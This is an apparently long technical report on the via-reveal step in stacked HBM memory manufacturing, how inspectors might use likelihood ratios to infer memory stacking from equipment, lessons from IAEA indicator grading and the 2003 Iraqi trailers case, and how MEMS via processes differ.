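If the depths of the deepest and shallowest vias on a wafer differ by 2%, 50 µm vias vary in depth by 1 µm. Grinding adds more variation because the grinder cuts parallel to the table under the carrier, so any unevenness in the carrier or the glue leaves the silicon too thick in some places and too thin in others. The packaging firm SPIL lists all these sources of error in Semiconductor Digest and says they compound. An SPTS manager told 3D InCites in 2014 that the silicon left over the vias typically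 varied by 2.5 to 5 µm across an incoming wafer.

If every tip must stand at least 1 µm above the silicon and tip heights vary by 5 µm, the tallest tips will be 6 µm high when the shortest reach 1 µm. If the heights vary by only 2 µm, the tallest will be 3 µm high. Taller tips leave more material to polish off, and their oxide spends longer in the plasma. But if the operator stops the etch too soon, some vias stay buried, and each buried via is a broken connection.

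Manufacturers can correct the unevenness during grinding and again during etching. Disco and the measurement company Lasertec combined a grinder with an infrared gauge that measures how much silicon lies over the vias. The grinder then tilts its table to leave that layer as even as possible. The etcher can also remove silicon faster at the centre of the wafer or at its edge. According to the SPTS manager, this usually brought the variation down to about 2 µm.

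The operator also has to know when to stop etching. The etcher that Mumford and colleagues used removes about 10 µm a minute, so a fixed etching time would often be wrong when thickness differs from wafer to wafer. Endpoint detection solves this with a sensor that detects the via tips as they emerge. The tips are hard to detect because they cover so little of the surface. SK Hynix's twelve-layer HBM3 stack has some 60,000 vias, or roughly 5,000 per chip. If each is 5 µm wide, the tips cover about 0.1% of a 100 mm² chip. According to a product description on 3D InCites, conventional sensors cannot detect the tips, while the one SPTS sells works even when they cover less than 0.01% of the wafer. Without such a sensor, the operator has to measure every wafer beforehand and adjust the etching time. The wet-etching system that Mauer and colleagues describe does this automatically.

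SK Hynix, a leading HBM producer, spent nine months comparing SPTS's sensor-equipped etcher with other plasma and wet systems, then adopted it for high-volume HBM production, according to SPTS's *Via Reveal for High Bandwidth Memory* (2021).

### What happens when copper escapes

Copper diffuses quickly through silicon. The liner and barrier block it along the wall of the via, but they don't protect the back of the wafer once a grinder cuts off the tip and spreads copper across it. DRAM is particularly vulnerable because its stored charge leaks away and must be refreshed regularly, and copper in the silicon makes it leak faster.

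For *Impacts of 3-D Integration Processes on Memory Retention Characteristics in Thinned DRAM* (2014), Tanaka, Fukushima and colleagues deliberately diffused copper into the backs of thinned DRAM chips at 300 °C. Retention time, which is how long the cells hold their data, fell sharply in chips whose backs had been finished by chemical-mechanical polishing, but not in chips finished by dry polishing, which uses no slurry. Koyanagi, Murugesan and colleagues, in *3D Integration and Reliability Challenges*, suggest that dry polishing leaves a layer of small defects that traps metal atoms before they reach the memory cells. Shimamoto, Miyazaki and colleagues (2012) found that copper contamination cut retention time to a third in chips less than 50 µm thick.

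A brief accident in production would probably do less damage than the 300 °C tests, because Kumar's process keeps all the back-side steps below 200 °C. Still, the results explain why memory makers leave silicon over the tips when they grind, then use a separate etch.

Thinning can harm DRAM even without copper. Tanaka and colleagues found that retention dropped sharply in chips thinner than 40 µm when they were mounted with resin underneath, and in chips thinner than 20 µm without the resin. HBM core chips are roughly 30 to 50 µm thick, already in the range where this matters.

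### Thinning without reveal

Manufacturers grind many kinds of chips thin to fit them into phones and smart cards, or to carry heat away from them. Even in an HBM stack, the top chip is only thinned, because it has no vias to expose.

Plain thinning stops at a chosen thickness or at an etch-stop layer built into the wafer. Chip Scale Review (2022), for example, describes a wafer thinned from the back to a silicon-germanium layer. A via reveal has to stop at thousands of via tips at varying depths, without damaging the oxide around them. The manufacturer must then insulate the back of the wafer and expose the copper.

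An inspector can learn little about vias from a grinder, a carrier bonder and a supply of very thin wafers. The etcher's endpoint sensor would be more informative, because SPTS (2021) lists one sensor for via reveal and a different, infrared one for thinning silicon to 45 µm or less. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also distinguishes the two activities in its export rules, which control reveal etchers more strictly than general equipment for working on the backs of thin wafers.

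### Vias that need no reveal

In via-last processing from the back, the manufacturer thins the wafer, then etches holes from the back that stop at a metal pad in the finished wiring. The copper filling each hole touches the pad at one end and reaches the back surface at the other, so there is no buried tip to expose. *TSV oxide etch-back optimization for the via-last integration scheme* (Rao, Cheemalamarri and Senthilkumar, 2023) counts this as an advantage of the method, although the method requires an extra etch to clear oxide from the pad.

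A via-last line can still superficially resemble a reveal line. Kumar's version of the process includes a carrier, a grinder and a silicon polish. The wafer can also be thinned further than any in HBM. *Wafer Thinning and Nano TSVs* (3D InCites, 2021) reports that Imec made vias 180 by 250 nm across through half a micrometre of silicon. These vias ran from the back to the front without a reveal.

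### Is reveal the most telling single step?

A plant that exposes vias from the back of the wafer must be handling wafers with blind vias, whether or not it made the vias itself. This step is arguably more telling than the earlier ones, because ordinary copper lines also deposit barrier metal, plate and polish, and makers of motion sensors etch deep into silicon without making vias. It also distinguishes these plants from via-last lines, which matters because many image sensors use via-last. Every HBM core wafer made by the usual via-middle route has to go through this step.

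Exposing the vias is very poor evidence that a plant stacks memory, mainly because interposers also go through this step. Amkor's *Through Silicon Via (TSV)* states that the packaging company does not form vias itself. It starts with wafers in which a foundry has already made blind vias, then thins them, exposes the vias and forms contacts on the back. The resulting interposers connect processors to HBM stacks that are already finished. The step is still good evidence that a plant packages advanced chips.

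The choice of a careful etch over grinding isn't conclusive evidence of memory either. A passive interposer can survive grinding straight into the copper, but Amkor uses the gentler "soft" reveal as well, and Kumar lists the same back-side steps in the same order for interposers and for chips with transistors. The wafers themselves would be much more informative, because a DRAM wafer contains dense arrays of memory cells and a passive interposer contains only wiring and vias.

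Finding a plasma reveal etcher is also weaker evidence than seeing the step performed, because the etcher's technology has other uses. SPTS's *Industry Leading High Rate/High Uniformity Blanket Silicon Etch Process* also offers it for making via holes and for some oxide etching. Conversely, a plant that used potassium hydroxide would have no plasma reveal etcher. Half-processed wafers with copper tips protruding from the back would be hard to explain without the reveal step, as would etching recipes that stop when the tips appear.

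If an inspector could check only one of the six steps, via reveal would be the best choice because it rules out more innocent explanations than any other step, although it does not rule out interposers.

But the absence of this exposure step may become weaker evidence that a manufacturer is not stacking memory. SAIMEMORY, a SoftBank subsidiary, is developing a stacked memory with Intel and the Taiwanese chipmaker PSMC. The manufacturer bonds the wafers together before making the vias, so there should be no buried tips to expose. The VLSI Symposium's *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet* (2026) describes a single type of via that connects directly to the wiring of every layer. The stack has one logic layer and eight DRAM layers, each with only about 3 µm of silicon, according to figure captions from the VLSI Symposium (2026).

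The partners plan prototypes in 2027 and mass production in 2029, according to Taiwanese press reports cited in TrendForce's *PSMC Joins Intel, SAIMEMORY to Demo 9-Layer Via-in-One Architecture* (2026). If they succeed, an inspector who finds no reveal step will no longer be able to rule out memory stacking.

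## When a set of tools is stronger evidence than one tool

If inspectors find via reveal and the other five steps at the same site, they should have stronger evidence of memory stacking than via reveal alone would provide. How much stronger depends mostly on how often lines that do not stack memory also run all six steps together, and much less on the number of steps.

### Likelihood ratios and prior odds

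An indicator is one observable fact that makes a hidden activity more or less likely, such as a deep etcher on the factory floor. Its likelihood ratio measures how far it should shift an inspector's opinion. If H stands for "this line stacks memory" and E for the finding, then

LR = P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the finding if the line stacks memory, divided by its probability if the line does anything else. A ratio of 1 means the finding is not evidence either way.

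To get from the ratio to a probability, the inspector also needs the prior odds, which are the odds that the line stacks memory before anyone makes the finding. Mortera and Dawid (2008), in *Probability and Evidence*, give the rule that connects them, a form of Bayes' theorem:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

They illustrate the prosecutor's fallacy with a murder on an island of 101 people. The culprit left a trace that matches 0.4% of the population, and the police arrest a random islander, who matches. On average, 0.4 of the 100 other islanders would also match by chance, so the probability of guilt is 1/1.4, or 71%. The prosecutor wrongly announces 99.6%. An inspector would make the same mistake by finding the full set of steps at a site and reporting a 95% chance of memory stacking because 95% of innocent lines lack the full set.

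"Not H" also has to cover every alternative to H. Fenton and Neil (2021), in *Calculating the Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence*, warn that the ratio is a valid measure of strength only when the two hypotheses together cover all the possibilities. An inspector who compared memory stacking with MEMS production alone might get an enormous ratio at a plant that makes interposers. The calculation therefore has to include every kind of innocent production line, in the proportions inspectors would encounter. These proportions depend on which sites the inspectors visit. Deep etchers would be common among MEMS makers and much rarer among fabs that make ordinary logic chips.

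### Why the full set is at least as strong as its rarest step

Suppose that stacking requires all six steps and that inspectors see every step a line has. Let pᵢ be the share of innocent lines that have step i, and p_all the share that have all six. A stacking line has every step with certainty, so the top of each fraction is 1:

LR(step i) = 1 / pᵢ

LR(all six) = 1 / p_all

Any innocent line with all six steps must have step i, so p_all cannot be larger than pᵢ for any step, including the rarest. The full set's likelihood ratio is therefore at least as high as that of the strongest single step. The two ratios are equal if every innocent line that has the rarest step also has the other five.

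The proof depends on stacking lines having all six steps, and some may not. A partner may do part of the work, and SAIMEMORY's planned stack would need no reveal. Without that assumption, dividing one ratio by the other gives a more general test:

LR(all six) / LR(step i) = P(other five | step i, H) / P(other five | step i, not H)

The full set is stronger evidence than step i alone only if, among lines that have step i, those that stack memory are more likely than innocent ones to have the other five steps too. If enough memory makers split the work between sites, finding all six steps at one site could be weaker evidence than finding the rarest step.

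The chain rule of probability shows what each step contributes. For innocent lines, with the steps numbered in any order, it reads:

p_all = P(S₁ | not H) × P(S₂ | S₁, not H) × … × P(S₆ | S₁ … S₅, not H)

Each term is the share of innocent lines that have the next step, among those that have all the earlier ones. If stacking lines always have all six steps, the full set's likelihood ratio is 1 divided by this product. A step that always accompanies the earlier ones in innocent lines has a term of 1 and adds no evidence. Polishing is probably close to this, because a line that plates copper into deep vias has to remove the surplus copper.

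### An example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 1 line in 100 stacks memory, so the prior odds are 1 to 99, and that reveal is the rarest of the six steps.

| Finding | Innocent lines that have it | Likelihood ratio | Probability of stacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep etcher | 60% | 1.7 | 1.7% |
| Reveal | 8% | 12.5 | 11% |
| All six steps | 5% | 20 | 17% |

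The same result can be expressed as a count of 10,000 lines, of which 100 stack memory and 9,900 do not. All 100 stacking lines have deep etchers, but so do 5,940 of the non-stacking lines. Checking for reveal reduces the non-stacking lines to 792, and checking for the full set reduces them to 495. An inspector who finds all six steps is therefore still about five times as likely to be at a non-stacking line as at a stacking one.

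The full set raises the probability tenfold compared with the etcher alone, but only by 50% compared with reveal alone. This is because most of the set's strength as evidence comes from reveal, its rarest member.

The chain rule shows where the rest comes from. Of every eight innocent lines that reveal vias, five have all the other steps and three do not. Suppose those three are packaging plants like Amkor's, which receive wafers that already contain vias. They sputter metal, plate copper and polish for other reasons, so finding those tools excludes none of them. Finding a deep etcher excludes all three, which multiplies the ratio by 8/5, or 1.6, and raises it from 12.5 to 20. If every remaining line also has the liner step, that step adds nothing, and all the evidence comes from two of the six steps, reveal and deep etching. The etcher is nearly worthless as evidence by itself, but here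 it excludes lines that the reveal step does not.

Inspectors also have to avoid counting the same fact twice. If they chose the site because trade records showed that it had bought a reveal etcher, the starting probability is already about 11%, and seeing the etcher there adds little. Mortera and Dawid make the general point that each new piece of evidence must be judged in light of everything the court has already heard.

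The result depends heavily on the prior and on the share of innocent lines that have all six steps. If only 1 line in 1,000 stacks memory, the full set gives a probability of 2%. If a trusted informant has already persuaded the inspectors that the chances are even, the full set gives 95%. With the original prior, it would give about 50% if 1% of innocent lines had all six steps instead of 5%. Nobody has published a count of such lines, so the best available substitute is to look at what MEMS, image-sensor and interposer makers run.

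### Why the separate ratios do not multiply

Multiplying the likelihood ratios for all six tools is valid only if the tools occur independently of one another on innocent lines. Suppose they do, and that 50% of innocent lines have the liner step, 40% barrier and seed, 30% copper plating and 50% polishing, along with the 60% that have a deep etcher and the 8% that have reveal. Only reveal is rare, but the product of the six percentages is 0.144%, so only about 14 of the 9,900 innocent lines would have all six. The likelihood ratio would be about 694 and the probability of stacking 88%.

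But the example has 495 such lines, and the right answer is 17%. Multiplication gives the wrong answer because factories don't buy each tool independently. A company that wants to make interposers buys tools for all the steps, since each tool is of little use without the rest. Multiplication counts that single decision as six independent events.

Balding (2010), in *Interpretation of DNA Evidence*, cites the well-known Californian robbery case People v. Collins. After a mathematics instructor had explained how to multiply probabilities, the prosecutor offered the jury several, including 1 in 10 for a black man with a beard and 1 in 4 for a man with a moustache. Multiplying these two gives 1 in 40, but most men with beards also have moustaches, so the true figure for both should be much nearer 1 in 10.

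Partial dependence reduces the total by less. In Fenton and Neil's worked case, a DNA match has a ratio of 100 and an eyewitness identification has a ratio of 5. If the two are independent, the total is 500. If the witness has heard about the DNA match first, the witness becomes more likely to pick out the suspect whether or not the suspect was there. Fenton and Neil put the probability at 0.9 if the suspect was there and 0.3 if not, so the identification contributes a factor of only 3, and the total is 300. In much the same way, an inspector who has been told that a plant is hiding something becomes more likely to report finding it, whether or not it is there.

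Multiplying can also understate the evidence. If companies that reveal vias almost never etch them, a line that doesn't stack memory would have both tools less often than the separate shares imply. This seems unlikely for the whole module, because any product with copper vias needs most of the same steps.

### Missed cases and false alarms

Inspectors will not see everything. Suppose they notice each tool with probability 0.9, independently of the others. At a stacking line, the probability that they see all six tools is 0.9⁶, or 53%. The probability that they see exactly five is 6 × 0.9⁵ × 0.1, or 35%, so they see at least five 89% of the time. If a rule required all six, inspectors would therefore fail to identify nearly half of stacking lines.

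Overlooked tools make it less common to see all six, but seeing all six still has a likelihood ratio of 20. Inspectors overlook tools at innocent lines just as often, so the 53% appears in both the top and the bottom of the ratio and cancels out.

Accepting five tools instead of six catches more stacking lines, but it also flags innocent lines that have only five. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that another 10% of innocent lines have every step except reveal. Three possible rules then compare as follows.

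| Rule for raising an alarm | Stacking lines caught, of 100 | Innocent lines caught, of 9,900 | Chance that an alarm is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six seen | 53 | 263 | 17% |
| Any five or more seen | 89 | 1,023 | 8% |
| Reveal and at least four others seen | 83 | 409 | 17% |

Under the "any five" rule, each extra stacking line caught comes with about 21 extra false alarms. Many false alarms would be acceptable if each led only to a request for more documents, which is a small burden, but not if each led to a public accusation.

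The last rule does much better because it requires the rare step but allows a common one to be missing. Which tool is missing matters more than how many are missing. If inspectors see the five front-side steps but no reveal, the likelihood ratio is about 0.95, so the finding barely changes the odds. If they see everything except a polisher, they have probably overlooked the polisher, and the ratio is still 20. These results hold only because the example contains no innocent lines that lack only polishing.

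It is also doubtful that inspectors would miss each tool independently, since a locked building could hide the whole module at once. If misses always came together, inspectors would see all six tools 90% of the time and none the other 10%, and accepting five tools instead of six would gain nothing. But an owner who knew the rule could defeat the requirement for six by hiding a single machine, presumably the reveal etcher.

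### How the IAEA grades nuclear indicators

Nuclear inspectors already work with long lists of ambiguous equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps a reference work called the physical model, first drafted in the late 1990s, which describes every step of the nuclear fuel cycle and the equipment, materials and techniques each step involves. Reed and Feldman (2021), in *Reorganizing the Physical Model to Enhance Its Value*, explain that each indicator is graded strong, medium or weak according to how specific it is to one step. Agency staff and outside consultants assign the grades from their own assessments.

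A specific indicator has a small number on the bottom of the likelihood ratio, because few other activities would produce it. Reed and Feldman, who work at US national laboratories, propose a separate grade for how necessary an indicator is, which concerns the number on top. Their example is the rotor of a gas centrifuge, the spinning tube that enriches uranium. Manufacturers can make it from maraging steel, a very strong alloy, or from carbon fibre, so a centrifuge programme might have either material without the other.

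Both grades would be useful for via tools. A deep etcher would rate low for specificity but high for necessity, so confirming that a site has none would be strong evidence that it does not make its own vias. Plasma reveal etchers would rate higher for specificity but lower for necessity, since potassium hydroxide can do the same job. With only the IAEA's present grade, an inspector would have little guidance on how to interpret a missing tool.

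Reed and Feldman would also grade indicators by the stage of a project. In their example, a filament-winding machine, which makes centrifuge parts, points to a programme that is preparing to enrich uranium, but it would not be found in a working enrichment plant. They also want to mark materials that matter wherever they are found. Uranium hexafluoride occurs in several steps of the fuel cycle, so it does not identify a particular step, but inspectors would always want to know why it was there. The nearest equivalent for memory stacking might be DRAM wafers with space reserved for vias.

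The IAEA's physical model grades indicators one at a time, so the grades alone can't show whether three weak indicators come from three separate activities or from a single innocent one. The IAEA leaves that judgment to State Evaluation Groups, its teams of analysts for each country, who place the indicators on a map of the fuel cycle. They also consider whether the same items might point to a different step, or to related work that the country has no duty to declare.

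### The Iraqi trailers

In April and May 2003, Kurdish and US forces in northern Iraq found two trailers carrying a steel reactor vessel, water tanks, an air compressor, a large chiller and equipment for collecting gas. The CIA took the vessel for a fermentor, a tank for growing microbes. In *Iraqi Mobile Biological Warfare Agent Production Plants* (2003), the agency called biological weapons "the only consistent, logical purpose" for the vehicles. It had considered other uses and, according to The Washington Times (2003), set out to rebut New York Times suggestions that the trailers made biological pesticides or refurbished anti-aircraft missiles.

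Iraqi officials said the trailers made hydrogen for weather balloons, which artillery units use. The CIA called this a plausible cover story. It conceded that the gas collection system and the caustic chemical in the vessel were consistent with making hydrogen as well as weapons, but objected that the trailer would make hydrogen inefficiently and was larger than the equipment usually used for this.

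Engineers who had just examined the trailers disagreed with the CIA. Their preliminary report, the US Defense Intelligence Agency's *Technical Engineering Exploitation of Iraqi Suspect BW-Associated Trailers* (2003), is dated 27 May, two days before The Washington Times reported the CIA's view. The team concluded that the trailer could not serve as a biological production system as configured, and that it appeared to be for making a gas by chemical reaction. They had not yet determined whether that gas was hydrogen.

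Their full report, The Jefferson Project's *Technical Engineering Exploitation Report of Iraqi Suspect BW-Associated Trailers* (2003), followed in June. The vessel had no stirrer, no effective means of sterilisation and no ports for the sensors that fermentation normally needs. A 24-hour fermentation run would have filled about 160 gas cylinders, but the trailer held only five at a time, so the crew would have had to change them every 45 minutes. The compressor sat in what looked like an explosion-proof box, which makes sense for a flammable gas but has no use in fermentation. The engineers did think making hydrogen this way carried a serious risk of explosion. They also noted that fermentation can happen in "virtually any empty vessel", so the trailer's ability to ferment something proved very little.

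The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for Iraqi weapons after the invasion, later listed eleven features that a working fermentor must have. The trailer had none of them, and adding ten of the eleven would have required major changes. The group judged that the makers had almost certainly built the trailers to produce hydrogen.

The CIA matched the equipment it found against a weapons plant but gave too little weight to what was missing. Fermentation and hydrogen generation both need tanks, a chiller and a compressor, so each additional match added almost no evidence of a weapons plant. The missing sterilisation system should have sharply lowered the probability that the trailer was one. Checking for six steps is better only if inspectors record missing equipment as readily as they record matches.

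The prior was also wrong. The agency's confidence rested partly on a chemical engineer who claimed to have managed such a plant and who recognised the trailer in photographs. This source, known as Curveball, had made the story up, according to Carnegie Endowment (2005), a commentary on a US commission's findings. ISG's *Biological Warfare* also reports severe doubts about the source's credibility. The informant in the invented example above raises the prior in the same way. With even prior odds, a set of tools with a likelihood ratio of 20 gives a probability of 95%, which drops back to 17% when the informant's story is discredited.

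Evidence against the theory hardly changed the analysts' minds. Early samples tested negative for five biological agents and for the nutrients used to grow them. The CIA said it had expected this because the Iraqis had probably cleaned the vehicle. If so, a negative result was about equally likely whether or not the theory was true, and should have left the odds unchanged. But the agency also treated the caustic in the vessel and the fresh paint as possible signs of cleaning, although the hydrogen process uses caustic as an ingredient.

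Investigators showed the equipment to six Iraqis who had worked on the country's biological weapons programme or helped to hide it, but their answers did not settle what it was for either. One was about 95% sure it was for biological use, and another was 85% sure but later lowered that to 80%. A third said that anyone who called it biological should be fired. Those asked whether it was for making hydrogen dismissed the idea.

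ISG learned much more about the trailers from paperwork. It obtained the 2001 contract with the Republican Guard's artillery, the specifications, and records of a December 2002 trial in which the trailer filled five cylinders and the crew launched a weather balloon. The CIA had held it against Iraq that nobody had declared the system to the United Nations, but according to ISG, the company that built the trailers had listed a hydrogen production station in its declaration that December.

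## Which steps MEMS lines have and which they lack

MEMS makers routinely buy deep etchers, so they run many of the lines that inspectors would have to rule out. Most of these lines lack many steps of the full TSV module. When MEMS makers do make vias, they often use silicon instead of copper as the conductor, and the via often runs through a wafer so thick that it needs no reveal step. But at least two MEMS foundries sell copper vias, and one offers vias with twice the depth-to-width ratio of those in HBM.

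### What MEMS makers need from a via

A MEMS accelerometer detects movement with a tiny silicon weight on silicon springs. The manufacturer cuts the weight free with a deep etcher, hollows out the space around it and bonds a second wafer on top as a cap. *Through Silicon Vias in MEMS packaging, a review*, by Sordo, Collini and colleagues, says that many such sensors work best in a vacuum. Their electrical connections therefore have to leave the cavity without letting air in, and a via through the cap can provide that route.

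MEMS makers can connect a sensor to its circuit without TSVs. The Heterogeneous Integration Roadmap's *MEMS and Sensor Integration* (2026), an industry planning document, describes makers who still place the sensor chip beside its circuit chip and join the two with fine wires. Others stack the chips and wire them together at the edges, or bond a whole sensor wafer to a circuit wafer. Makers use TSVs when a design needs especially clean signals. A line that relies on wires needs only the first of the six steps, plus the oxide and metal tools found in any chip plant.

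MEMS makers have mass-produced through-silicon vias for years. Evertiq's *STMicro with industry first* reports that STMicroelectronics was the first to use them in high-volume MEMS, where they replaced wires between stacked chips. Wang (2015), in *3-D Integration and Through-Silicon Vias in MEMS and Microsensors*, writes that this kind of stacking makes it possible to combine MEMS with circuits made by different processes.

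### Vias made of silicon

Silicon with plenty of phosphorus or a similar dopant conducts well enough for many sensors, so one option is to fill the via with polysilicon, a film of many small silicon crystals deposited from a gas. Sordo and colleagues, at the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, use it in a motion sensor. They etch slots through the cap wafer, each about ten times as long as it is wide, and grow oxide on the walls in a furnace. The wafer can withstand the heat because it has no transistors or metal on it yet. They then bond the cap to the sensor wafer, fill the slots with polysilicon, remove the surplus with a plasma and add metal pads. In a wafer 400 µm thick, each via should have a resistance of about 50 ohms.

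This process includes a deep etch and a liner, although the liner is formed in a furnace instead of a deposition chamber. It has no barrier, seed, copper or polishing steps. It also doesn't need a reveal step, because the slots already go all the way through the cap.

Some polysilicon vias do need a reveal step. In *Assessment and Characterization of Stress Induced by Via-First TSV Technology*, Parès, De Crecy and colleagues etched ring-shaped trenches about 100 µm deep and filled them in three rounds. They polished the front, glued the wafer to a carrier, then ground and polished the back until the vias appeared. A line can therefore have a carrier, a grinder and a reveal step without plating any copper.

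Silex, a Swedish MEMS foundry, uses the wafer itself as the conductor in its Sil-Via product. *Vertical through-wafer insulation* (Himes, 2013) describes how Silex starts with a heavily doped wafer, etches a narrow ring-shaped trench through it and fills the trench with an insulator. The post of silicon inside the ring carries the current. A post 100 µm wide and 430 µm long has a resistance of 0.5 to 1 ohm. Silex put the process into production in 2005, reached a peak of 2,000 wafers a month and had shipped more than 50,000 wafers by 2013. The deep etch is the only one of the six steps that Sil-Via clearly shares with memory stacking.

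Other companies sell similar products. Bosch's *Advanced packaging* describes vias through up to 300 µm of silicon, with an air gap to reduce their capacitance. Teledyne DALSA's *TSVs* lists silicon vias as standard in the foundry's process for motion sensors.

### Tungsten and how deep it can go

Chipmakers already use tungsten for the tiny plugs that connect transistors to the wiring. They deposit it from a gas, so it needs no plating bath or copper seed. It also expands much less than copper when heated, which makes it attractive for vias.

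Tungsten is known for shallow vias, but it has also been used for deeper ones. *CMOS-Compatible Through Silicon Vias for 3D Process Integration*, by Tsang, Andry and colleagues at IBM (2007), reports measurements of tungsten vias 50, 90 and 150 µm deep, and yields above 99.99%. Bob Patti of Tezzaron, a company that made stacked memory, told von Trapp, a blogger at 3D InCites, that tungsten vias could be at most about 20 µm deep, which is too strict as a general limit.

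The difference is probably due to the shape of the via, because tungsten is limited by film thickness. Parès and colleagues measured a stress of about 1.4 GPa in their tungsten and found that a film thicker than 1 µm bent the wafer too much for later processing. Film grows on both walls at once, so 1 µm of tungsten can close a gap 2 µm wide. A round hole of that width with an aspect ratio of 10:1 would be 20 µm deep, which matches Patti's figure.

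*A CMOS-compatible Process for Fabricating Electrical Through-vias in Silicon* (Andry, Tsang and colleagues, 2006) describes IBM's ring-shaped vias, which were about 50 µm across with a trench 4 µm wide. Such a ring has more than a hundred times the cross-section of a round hole 2 µm wide, but the tungsten only has to fill a narrow gap. The team mounted the wafer on glass and thinned it to expose the vias, producing a module about 60 µm thick with more than 51,000 of them.

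Rings don't remove the problem entirely. In Parès and colleagues' trenches, the first tungsten film peeled off the walls. A lower-stress recipe allowed a 1.7 µm film, but the 4 µm trenches still had gaps after repeated deposition and etching. Bosch leaves its tungsten vias hollow and offers them up to 50 µm deep.

Tungsten could therefore get through an HBM core chip, which is 30 to 50 µm thick. The obstacle is area, since a ring 50 µm across takes up a hundred times the space of a round via 5 µm across. If memory makers thinned their chips to 20 µm or less, they could use small solid tungsten vias instead. Patti said that Tezzaron's memories, unlike most others, used only tungsten vias. So a plant without a copper plating line could still be making stacked memory.

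### Hollow and solid copper

Some MEMS makers plate copper without filling the hole. Silex's Met-Via, a metal alternative to Sil-Via, consists of two etched holes that meet inside the wafer and are lined with copper plated from both sides. Himes says the hollow centre lets the copper flex as it expands. The wafer stays thick, so this via doesn't need a reveal either.

Andry and colleagues had practical reasons for not filling wide holes. Their copper test vias had a core 28 µm wide, and plating about 10 µm onto the walls already required a very long polish. They considered 5 µm of plating a practical upper limit, and expected a solid plug as wide as the core to be unstable when heated. Only 62% to 64% of the test chains with partly filled vias, each with 204 links, conducted from end to end, compared with about 95% of the chains with tungsten rings.

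Teledyne DALSA, by contrast, advertises completely filled copper vias 5 µm wide and 100 µm deep, an aspect ratio of 20:1, about twice that of HBM vias. A photograph of a copper-filled trench "before planarization" suggests that the foundry polishes away the excess copper. If it coats and seeds its holes in the usual way, it can perform the first five steps at more demanding dimensions than HBM's. These are the company's own claims, and it gives no yields or production volumes.

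Like other via-last lines, the foundry's line should not need the sixth step, the reveal, because it makes these vias after bonding and thinning the wafer.

Atomica's *Through Silicon Vias (TSVs) and Interposers* lists two sizes of copper via, 15 µm wide by 50 µm deep and 50 µm wide by 250 µm deep. Atomica, which calls itself the largest MEMS foundry in the United States, says at least one of its current products has nearly 140,000 metal-filled vias per wafer. A standard wafer is much thicker than 250 µm, so someone has to thin it before or after making the vias. If Atomica thins it afterwards, it probably runs all six steps.

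Many MEMS lines therefore lack copper filling, thick copper polishing and reveal, but not all do. The table shows where the main types of via differ from the TSV module.

| Via | Liner | Barrier and seed | Filling | Polishing | Reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon through a full cap wafer | Furnace oxide | None | Polysilicon | Plasma etch instead | None |
| Polysilicon, 100 µm deep | Furnace oxide | None | Polysilicon | Yes | Yes |
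| Sil-Via | Insulator fills the trench | None | None: the wafer conducts | Not stated | None |
| Tungsten ring | Furnace oxide | Barrier only | Tungsten | Yes | Yes |
| Met-Via | Yes | Probably | Copper on the walls | Not stated | None |
| Teledyne DALSA copper | Probably | Probably | Solid copper | Probably | Thinning comes first |

All six types begin with a deep etch. The polysilicon and tungsten rows show that reveal and copper plating don't always go together.

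### MEMS that sit on top of circuits

MEMS makers also stack wafers. According to EEJournal, mCube built an accelerometer entirely in one fab by placing a MEMS wafer with TSVs on a circuit wafer and adding a cap. In China, MEMSensing and the chipmaker SMIC announced an accelerometer stacked on its circuit in a package about 1.1 mm square, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *MEMSensing Launches the World's Smallest Commercial 3-Axis Accelerometer*. An inspector at such a plant would find wafers with vias and the equipment to bond them, but each stack has only two or three layers, and none of them is DRAM.

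These are older products, and more recent work doesn't point clearly towards copper. The 2026 roadmap still presents wires as a normal way to connect stacked MEMS. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Wafer-Level Stacking Scheme Based on Hybrid Etching and Low-Temperature Bonding*, call three-dimensional stacking inevitable for motion sensors, but they emphasise obstacles in etching and joining hollow structures.

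Researchers at the University of Freiburg designed a via to avoid most of the TSV module (Ghanam, Woias and Goldschmidtböing, 2025, *MEMS Pressure Sensors with Novel TSV Design for Extreme Temperature Environments*). They leave the holes empty. When they press the two halves of the sensor together, a gold bond around each hole seals it and makes the electrical connection. The process needs no grinding, polishing or electroplating, and the sensor works at up to 350 °C.

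### How far MEMS vias are from memory vias

The largest differences are in the number of vias and the size of the wafers.

| | Sil-Via | Atomica copper | Teledyne DALSA copper | HBM core chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer diameter | 150 or 200 mm | 150 or 200 mm | 200 mm | 300 mm |
| Via width | 100 µm | 15 or 50 µm | 5 µm | About 5 µm or less |
| Via depth | 430 µm | 50 or 250 µm | 100 µm | About 30 to 50 µm |
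| Aspect ratio | 4:1 | 3:1 or 5:1 | 20:1 | About 10:1 |

ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports more than 20,000 TSVs for an HBM4 part measuring 12.8 by 11 mm. If that figure is for a single chip, it means about 140 vias per square millimetre, or roughly 9 million on a 300 mm wafer. Atomica's 140,000 vias come to 4 to 8 per square millimetre, depending on wafer size. Even the older HBM3 chips, with about 5,000 vias each, have several times that density.

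A plant's copper use would be a misleading measure of how many vias it makes. Atomica's larger via has 500 times the volume of a memory via 5 µm wide and 50 µm deep. A wafer with 140,000 of these larger vias, all filled with copper, would hold about as much copper as 70 million memory vias, or nearly eight times as much as the HBM4 wafer. A small MEMS line could therefore use a lot of plating solution.

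### Which differences could change

Sensors don't need many vias. A motion sensor needs only a small fraction of the thousands of connections in a memory chip. MEMSensing's accelerometer, with a footprint of just over one square millimetre, would have room for 49 vias even at Bosch's widest spacing of 150 µm. The Heterogeneous Integration Roadmap finds that sensors, unlike digital chips, show no trend towards higher pin counts, partly because many sensors stop working well if they get too small.

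Most sensors also don't need copper. A polysilicon via with 50 ohms of resistance and the 0.7 picofarads of capacitance that Sordo and colleagues give passes signals up to about 4.5 gigahertz, far above the frequencies an accelerometer produces. Memory vias need lower resistance because they also have to supply power to the chips above. With the resistivities that Parès and colleagues give, a via 50 µm deep with a core 4.6 µm wide would have a resistance of about 0.09 ohms in copper and 3 ohms in polysilicon.

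Copper can also harm a sensor, because the stress from its expansion can disturb a delicate moving part or the vacuum around it. SINTEF bonds its wafers at a temperature too high for metal, so it can add metal only after bonding. Ghanam and colleagues add that grinding and polishing can damage the thin membrane of a pressure sensor. MEMS makers therefore have good physical reasons to avoid the later steps of the TSV module.

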